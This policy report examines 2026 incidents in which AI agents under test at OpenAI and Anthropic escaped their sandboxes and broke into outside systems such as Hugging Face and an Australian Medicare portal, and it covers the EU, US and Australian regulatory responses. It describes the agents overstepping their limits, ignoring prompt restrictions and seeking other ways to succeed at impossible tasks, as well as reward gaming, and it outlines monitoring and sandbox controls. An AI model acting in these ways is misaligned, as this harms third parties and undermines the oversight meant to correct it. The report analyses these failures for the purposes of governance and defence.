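The deadline for hiring an auditor is part of a voluntary agreement and has no legal force. A company that misses it faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems fair, because a promise with a date is easier to check, and a company that misses the date while its competitors meet it will face pressure to explain why.

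Under the accord, the auditor need only be "independent" and "external". The accord does not define independence, license auditors or list approved firms. A company could therefore choose and pay an accounting firm, a security consultancy or a non-profit such as METR. Unlike a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would have no licence to lose for poor work. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so competent auditors may also be hard to find.

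The order of the deadlines is also odd. The companies must hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor who started right away would have no agreed standards to audit against.

It is too early to say which companies have complied, since they had four weeks left when they set the dates. Some could meet the commitment by doing almost nothing. METR was already evaluating Anthropic's models with access to internal data in the autumn, and the accord allows companies to use an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, so Anthropic could keep its promise by naming METR on 31 December without changing its practice. A first outside audit at a company that had never allowed one would be much better evidence that the accord works, particularly if the auditor published the results. Under the four layers, the results go to the board committee, with no promise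 to publish them.

### Trump's position from July to November

In late July, when reporters asked about the breaches, Trump said "We're looking at controls". On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he hosted the signing of a safety accord, which he compared to a constitution. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

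His tone on the risks had clearly softened, but his view of binding rules had changed much less. On 19 November Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two November remarks are compatible if "guardrails" means precautions that companies adopt themselves, like those in the accord.

The President's speeches are also a poor guide to what his administration will do. It had blocked two models on security grounds three months before the "hoax" remark, and a company trying to predict federal policy would have learned more from Lutnick's letter.

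### Informal pressure compared with a statute

Speed is the best argument for acting without Congress. Lutnick's order took Fable 5 offline three days after its release, while every federal bill to regulate frontier models is still waiting for a vote. The accord calls for companies to hire auditors within 93 days of signing. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the largest developers might not have to hire a verifier until about 18 months after enactment. This comparison somewhat overstates the accord's speed, because the accord sets no date for a finished audit.

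Informal methods are also flexible. Lutnick could restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations before everyone else, and the task force could ask for reports of an event that legislators had not defined. Just Security suggests that the department may have no alternative to private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

One drawback of this approach is secrecy. The government did not publish Lutnick's letter when it sent it, and Anthropic said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Other developers therefore couldn't learn from the episode which weaknesses to fix. Lutnick's order also had no expiry date, unlike an order under the FRONTIER Act.

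Private orders also make favouritism hard to rule out. In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security notes that this led some people to suspect the government was targeting Anthropic again in June. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI also had to limit a release that month, but it received a request rather than an order. Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request before it received its order. But if weaker models could do everything that worried officials about Fable 5, it is hard to see why only Anthropic needed a licence. The government also chose which organisations got Mythos 5 back early, which gave them an advantage over competitors that had to wait.

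Officials can quickly drop a policy that was quick to make. That helped in June, when a questionable order lasted 18 days instead of the years it can take to amend a law. But it weakens the accord, because a company deciding whether to spend heavily on controls has to guess whether anyone will still care in 2029. Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office, and Trump's successor could ignore the accord just as easily.

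The companies may keep their promises anyway, because they know what the Commerce Department can do to them. But the department's power to act isn't tied to whether they keep those promises. A company could hire an excellent auditor and still receive a letter like Lutnick's, or skip the audit and stay on good terms with the White House. So it has more reason to please officials than to improve its controls. On the day it lost its models, and again when it got them back, Anthropic called for Congress to write the power to block unsafe models into law and apply it equally to every developer.

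## The European Union's binding duties and Australia's withdrawn guardrails

The European Commission already has much of the power that Anthropic wants Congress to create. Since 2 August 2026, its officials have been able to demand documents from AI developers, test their models, and press for dangerous models to be withdrawn from the European market. Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails in 2024, dropped them in December 2025, and began planning binding safety rules again after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website.

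### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Enforcement had to wait another year, and some press reports in July mistakenly described the Act itself as coming into force on 2 August. The duties already bound OpenAI and Anthropic when their models broke into other organisations, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring them.

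The Act calls companies that put a model on the market "providers", and its strictest duties apply to those whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and the Commission can designate others. California's threshold is ten times higher, so a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would normally fall under the European duties but not California's.

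Under Article 55 of the Act, the provider of such a model must:

1. test it with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming, and document the results;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

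The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The European duty goes further than California's because a company could violate the European duty even while following its own safety framework, if that framework is weak.

In practice, companies keep a lot of influence over what the duty means. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they are not required to disclose these as decisions. An official who receives a complete set of test results may not learn that the company stopped testing early.

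### The Code of Practice and its deadlines

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines, in days, for what the Act requires "without undue delay." Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

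| Type of incident | First report due after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has published a template for these reports and stated that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

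OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so its five-day deadline was 25 July. Anthropic had found its three break-ins by 24 July, which gave it until 29 July. A Commission official told Reuters that both companies had informed the Commission before they went public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, so it met its deadline if a private briefing counts as a report. Anthropic published on 30 July, so its briefing could have met the deadline or missed it by a day.

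### The Commission's powers and fines

The AI Office usually begins with informal talks. The EU AI Act Newsletter described these "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's main tool before August, with formal powers reserved for when talks fail. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information, and under Article 92 it can access a model to evaluate it. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk revealed by an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

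The Act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the same maximum applies to supplying incomplete information. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's law. The 7 per cent maximum that Reuters and others have quoted applies to other parts of the Act, such as its bans on certain uses of AI.

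The Commission's power to withdraw a model is much less useful against breaches like those of July. It covers what a company offers to customers in Europe, but OpenAI's agents were running inside the company's own test environment, so withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from Europe would not have stopped them.

Some of the other rules that became enforceable on 2 August have little to do with frontier safety. Chatbots must tell users they are not human, and deepfakes must carry labels. The AI Office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, which could matter a great deal, since staff at OpenAI saw warning signs months before anyone outside did. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, but its own staff is small for the job. Around the time of the Mythos announcement in the spring, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's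 *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

### Whether an unreleased model counts

Küsters, of the think tank cep, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty. Küsters points out that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that Article 55 binds providers of models already on it. OpenAI was running an internal test and had never released the model chiefly responsible. Companies do their most demanding tests before a release, so on this reading the Act does not apply when the danger is greatest.

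This argument is weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol. DIGITAL SME stresses in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that Sol is a released product available in Europe, and that OpenAI therefore has duties to secure it and report serious incidents. The Act's definition covers incidents that a system causes "directly or indirectly", so OpenAI could hardly escape these duties by showing that the research model did most of the damage. It could more plausibly argue that the copy of Sol under test was not the product, because OpenAI had made it less likely to refuse.

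The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned one.

Anthropic's duty to report may differ from one break-in to the next. It had not released one of the three models. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 became products, but the tests were meant to measure their hacking ability before release, so either could still have been unreleased when it broke in. It would be strange if the duty to report a break-in depended on whether it happened a week before launch or a week after.

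### Whether the harm was serious enough

Article 3(49) of the Act, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system has led to any of four outcomes: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Many of these terms are undefined or only vaguely defined.

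The July breaches hurt nobody, none of the known victims runs a power grid, and the known property damage is modest. The fundamental rights category is more likely to apply, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and if those rows described people in Europe, a lawyer could argue that the breach falls into this category. Anthropic has not named the company, so outsiders can't check whose data it was.

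Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack. They add that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Code supports the Commission's view, since it sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches and both companies signed it. But a court would still start with the four kinds of harm in the Act, and a voluntary code can't add to them.

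The definition is still wider than California's in one respect, because a single death caused by an AI system meets it, with no need to show loss of control or theft of weights. Neither law clearly covers a near miss in which nobody is hurt.

### What the Commission has done since July

On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had written to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The letters were the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

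In September the Commission turned to incidents that outsiders had discovered. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the remedies a company planned. The Next Web, following Reuters, understood him to confirm that OpenAI had filed a report on the German wiki its agents had taken over. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach and not the wiki. Both outlets appear to rely on the same warning, so one may have mistaken which incident the report was about.

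Euractiv also found a clearer omission in OpenAI's reporting. Independent researchers had revealed that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. The researchers believed the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly, which the Act's wording allows.

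On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. It isn't clear whether the requests were among the August letters or came later.

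As of early December, the Commission had announced no fines or model restrictions. Four months is a short time for a European investigation, and the companies can contest how far the Act reaches. But the AI Office did not accept the companies' own accounts as enough and asked them questions. This differs from California, where officials decided that the Hugging Face breach was below their threshold.

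In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the research organisation GovAI criticises the EU for not requiring independent investigations of incidents or requiring developers to share the lessons with each other. GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and wants developers to preserve specified data. Küsters suggests that the Commission could use the Code or guidance to clarify how the rules apply to tests before release, which would be quicker than amending the Act but easier to challenge. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs.

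### Australia's ten guardrails and why the government dropped them

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its proposal in September 2024. The guardrails would have applied to high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions about employment, and to the most capable general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them. Developers and the organisations using their systems would have had to:

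1. set up and publish a process for accountability;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models and monitor them in use;
5. make meaningful human control possible;
6. tell people about AI decisions, AI conversations and AI-generated content;
7. give affected people a way to challenge a result;
8. share information with other firms in the supply chain;
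9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. undergo assessments to certify compliance.

Much of Australia's proposal resembles the EU's approach. Its ten guardrails gave broader protection than Article 55 to people affected by everyday decisions, but they covered frontier AI accidents less thoroughly because none required notifying the government of one.

The proposal lost support in 2025 as the government came to see AI mainly as a source of growth. That August, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. It recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had reviewed where existing laws fell short. The National AI Plan of December 2025 largely adopted this reasoning. It relied mainly on existing regulators applying existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer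 protection, to AI. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and look for gaps.

There is a sensible case for this order of work, because a general AI law can duplicate duties companies already have. But the approach depends on somebody noticing the gaps before they cause trouble. Australia's existing rules on data breaches mostly require the organisation holding the data to report a breach. They are of little use when only the developer of the intruding agent knows about the intrusion.

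### The July plan and the Medicare breach

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a plan to legislate AI standards by early 2027. Harvey and Youssef write that the plan was expected to address education and training, workplace rights and productivity, and faster approval of data centres. None of these concerns how a frontier developer tests or contains its models.

The OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures that month made the omission conspicuous. Walayat Hussain of the Australian Catholic University called for stronger containment, continuous monitoring, reliable shutdown controls and independent testing before companies deploy advanced agents widely. Germaine Tan Shu Ting of the security firm Darktrace found the disclosures reassuring but said "we will never know" whether the same thing was happening elsewhere.

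In June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance programme, and reached three other government systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September, in an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

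By late September, the Australian government was considering mandatory breach reporting for its 2027 laws, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies and announced an AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". The bill is due in Parliament in 2027, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters report.

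The new plan plainly covers frontier developers. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists six obligations under consideration. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, report incidents to the government quickly, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. Several closely resemble the guardrails the government dropped eleven months earlier.

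The recommendations are more tentative than the headlines. Under one, the government would "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, and under another it would explore legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. A third is a suggested "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. Fischer and Presta note that the main American computer-crime statute requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to apply when an agent acts on its own. The Australian offence would avoid this difficulty because prosecutors would only have to examine the company's precautions. But "reasonable steps" would need some definition so that developers could tell in advance how much monitoring was enough.

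OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that notification was voluntary. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wanted the people in charge to face criminal liability because he considered the companies almost too rich to fine. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would carry out the independent tests and how anyone would know the testers were competent.

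### What each approach obliges a developer to do today

| | European Union, in force | Australia, in force | Australia, planned for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Assess and reduce them | No duty specific to AI | Identify and manage them |
| Security | Protect the model and its hardware | No duty specific to AI | Controls at every stage of development |
| Incidents | Report serious ones without undue delay, or within 2 to 15 days under the Code | At the company's discretion | Notify "rapidly", with no time limit yet |
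| Outside testing | Commission can demand access | Voluntary | AI Safety Institute would test models |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | None specific to AI | Not set, possibly criminal |

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, sells its model Tern in the EU and Australia and has signed the Code. On 3 March an agent running on Tern breaks into the booking systems of a clinic in Lyon and another in Perth, and Larkfield finds out on 5 March. On the Commission's reading of the rules, Larkfield must report to the AI Office by 10 March. It does not have to tell the Australian government anything. If the agent had been running only on Tern's unreleased successor, Larkfield's lawyers could advise that it had no duty in Europe either.

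OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 allows a similar rough comparison. The company told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach within a day or so of recognising it, but took about a month to tell Australia about Medicare. The European duty may explain some of the difference. However, it seems to have had most effect where OpenAI could not have kept quiet for long anyway. Hugging Face had already announced its breach, and OpenAI filed nothing formal in Brussels about RubyGems.

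Australia's planned law could close a gap in the European Act by requiring security controls "across all stages of development", including while a company is still testing a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. Whether the bill keeps that wording will matter more than the size of its fines. When a reporter asked whether the Medicare breach would have violated the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

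## What OpenAI and Anthropic changed after their incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began changing how they train and test models, months before any law proposed in response to the breaches could apply to them. Most of what is known about these changes comes from the companies' own announcements.

### OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed these workloads one by one and let some resume under tighter controls. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage.

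OpenAI imposed a longer pause on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced that the company had halted this training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller ones. By 23 October OpenAI was resuming frontier training with stronger defences, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

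The biggest practical change was in monitoring. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the breach began. Since August it has required monitoring for every training run or test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, then an upcoming model, the rule covered any use with tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from 29 October, extends monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

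OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging an activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A serious case should therefore stop within about an hour of detection. The default was the opposite on 27 June, when on-call staff let a flagged run continue. A person still has to decide whether to pause, but OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

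OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. If the estimate is right, monitoring is a substantial practical change, but its cost also gives OpenAI a lasting reason to cut back once public attention fades.

OpenAI is now training models to report a broken or impossible task, ask for clarification or stop. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack were among those 198. OpenAI is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. For staff, it is writing clearer rules on when they must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run.

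eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* asked whether these emergency measures would become permanent requirements in the next version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rules for severe risks. Later announcements lean that way without settling it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but the company was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November, treats sandboxing and monitoring as ordinary parts of development.

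### Anthropic's repairs, and the work it had already begun

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and later restarted them in stages. On 31 August, it admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

Anthropic's main addition is a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to break out of its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. For several weeks it paused the riskier training environments for unreleased models, and most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

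After reviewing the hacking tests in July, Anthropic used automated monitors to check transcripts from recent internal tests of all kinds. The monitors found no case in which a model had broken through Anthropic's own sandbox to reach outside resources. They did find configuration errors that models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

All three July break-ins involved an environment run by an outside firm. Anthropic therefore asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The testers should:

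1. keep hacking tests off the internet by default, and verify this before each one;
2. have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision;
3. confirm that the task is possible;
4. tell the model what it may and may not do;
5. monitor each run in real time and end any that leaves its permitted scope.

The third practice addresses a problem OpenAI found in ExploitGym, where agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to succeed. OpenAI is trying to train models to give up safely, while Anthropic wants testers to remove the impossible tasks. The two approaches would work well together.

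The fourth is a response to Anthropic wrongly telling its models that they had no internet access. An instruction not to use the internet still applies even if somebody leaves the connection open. But instructions alone are a weak defence. OpenAI's agents ignored explicit limits in their prompts. Instructions seem to work better as part of a larger set of controls. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and the software that normally surrounds the models.

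Anthropic also changed its explanation of the break-ins. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by the end of August it blamed both. It thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

To study how such behaviour arises, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. Anthropic ran several of its public models through the same simulations, and none misbehaved as much. Faulty training environments are therefore a plausible contributor to the real incidents, though Anthropic does not think they were the only cause.

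Much of the work that Anthropic described in August predates the July breaches, so it can't count as a response to them. In February the company discarded three days of a training run after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems. It also began a company-wide security effort that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic concedes that these efforts did not cover evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran.

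### Which changes outsiders have confirmed

Anthropic has given outsiders more access than OpenAI has. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive it. Six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can make them redact some sensitive findings.

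In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it, but readers cannot judge that evidence for themselves.

METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called Anthropic's August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based this fairly brief review on the internal report alone, without the access that Anthropic announced in October.

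An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system for three weeks and found gaps in it (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). The tests covered the system as it stood on 21 July, so they provide a baseline for the later changes but do not confirm them. OpenAI says it has since fixed every fault that affected its production safeguards. METR has not evaluated that claim (Collins, 2026, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*).

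The table lists the main changes by date of announcement. One of them, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, is a voluntary scheme for publishing cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

| Announced by | Change | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | Review of 141,006 past test runs | Irregular took part, but it had supplied the faulty environment |
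| OpenAI, 18 August | Two-week training pause, with the largest run on hold | None public |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Stronger sandboxes and network isolation | None public |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Monitoring of all tool-using training and tests at Sol's level or above | None public; METR and Redwood staff tested the earlier system |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Clearer rules for escalating alerts and stopping runs | None public |
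| Anthropic, 31 August | Real-time classifier, stronger sandboxes and a pause in riskier training | None public |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Practices for outside testers | None public, though the testers would know |
| OpenAI, 16 September | Framework for disclosing misalignment | Anyone can read the first six reports, but not check for omissions |
| Anthropic, 15 October | Employee-like access for METR | METR published a high-access assessment in November |
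| OpenAI, 23 October | Offline training and test environments | None public; OpenAI used its own models to attack them |
| OpenAI, 29 October | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning runs at Astra's level or above | None public |

The access given to METR is the best-confirmed change on the list, but access is only a means of checking the others. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that it provides even that check. In Gyges's view, METR has too few staff, and some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it. This last point is the most serious. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

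In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, argues in a personal capacity that talk of verification is premature even with better access, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could test.

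That is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but it applies much less to most of the changes in the table. For example, an auditor with access to the logs could already check whether OpenAI's monitors were running during a particular test.

### What two open letters asked for

On 27 August, a day after OpenAI published its technical report on the breach, more than 100 signatories warned that there was only a "limited window" to strengthen cyber defences. The signatories included the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). They feared that AI would soon be used in sophisticated attacks on targets ranging from hospitals to technology firms.

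Better defences would help against any attacker, including a criminal with an open-weight model. They are a less satisfying answer to the July breaches, because the attacking agents belonged to two of the signatories. Organisations such as hospitals can fix their own software but can't monitor OpenAI's tests.

In a letter of 13 October, an international group of scientists predicted further and far more damaging incidents unless companies immediately changed how they develop and deploy AI (BNN Bloomberg, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, 2026). The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They called for strong sandboxes for models capable of hacking, including airgapping (disconnecting a system from the internet). They also called for more research on containment and an international body to standardise good practice.

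OpenAI's offline environments are the closest match to the first request. The company announced them ten days after the letter, too soon for the letter to have prompted the engineering. Anthropic's practices for testers also keep the internet off by default, but they are weaker than a strict airgap because they allow a connection to the model, which usually runs on the developer's servers, and exceptions for tests that need internet access.

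Neither company can create an international standard alone. Anthropic's practices might serve as a first draft of one, but for now they apply only to Anthropic and its testers.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division

Meta also disclosed in early August that one of its models had hacked another company, and Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test of its cyber capabilities, BNN Bloomberg reported. Much less is public about what Meta and Google changed afterwards than about what OpenAI and Anthropic did.

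BNN Bloomberg's list of companies with such incidents does not include SpaceX's AI division. Outsiders can't tell whether the division's models never broke into anything or whether it didn't look as hard as Anthropic did. Google, Meta and SpaceX all promised under the White House accord to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and an audit could supply some of the missing information if anyone publishes it.

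### What caused the changes

OpenAI's announcement clearly prompted Anthropic's search, which began two days later and which Anthropic said was a response to it. Political pressure was rising too, as the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act reached the House on the day the search began. Neither bill would have required a company to review its old tests, so disclosure can evidently spread between companies without a legal requirement. Anthropic went on to encourage other labs to carry out similar reviews.

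Anthropic decided to harden its sandboxes partly because OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped from one. Anthropic's own incidents had not exposed a weakness in a sealed sandbox, because its models had used an internet connection that was already open. Anthropic also used details from OpenAI's disclosure to build some of the simulations for its training experiment.

At OpenAI, the breach itself was the main cause of the first pause and much of the new security. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, told reporters that all of this work was meant to prevent another breach like the one at Hugging Face, but that the measures were "by no means sufficient", according to The Star's *OpenAI makes AI safety changes in wake of Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents had also attacked OpenAI's own network, so the company would have had good reason to secure it even if the public had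 never heard of the breach.

*OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model until it met stricter security controls. OpenAI had found that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company's April 2025 framework already required safeguards during development at that level, whether or not it planned to release the model. OpenAI might therefore have paused Astra even without the breach, although the breach must have made the rule harder to ignore.

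The behaviour of newer models probably mattered too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks it may have been the main reason for OpenAI's forceful reaction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

Publicity best explains OpenAI's framework for disclosing misalignment. The company promised the framework the day after outside researchers revealed that its agents had posted on a German wiki, and published it 11 days later. Without the publicity, it might eventually have written something similar, but probably not so soon.

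An outside test by Rein and Kaufman seems to have led to some narrower repairs. They gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report, and OpenAI says it fixed the production faults they found. Publicity probably didn't prompt the test, since it began on the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach and such deep access must have taken longer than that to arrange. Some of the August changes were already in progress during the test, so those are hard to attribute to the report.

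The evidence that law directly caused the changes is weak. Neither company cited a legal duty as the reason for its August changes, and California later decided that the Hugging Face breach was below its reporting threshold. Existing law did prompt OpenAI to publish its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, to address its obligations under California's law and the European Code of Practice. The framework covered loss of control, security and incident response, yet within weeks staff let the 27 June run continue.

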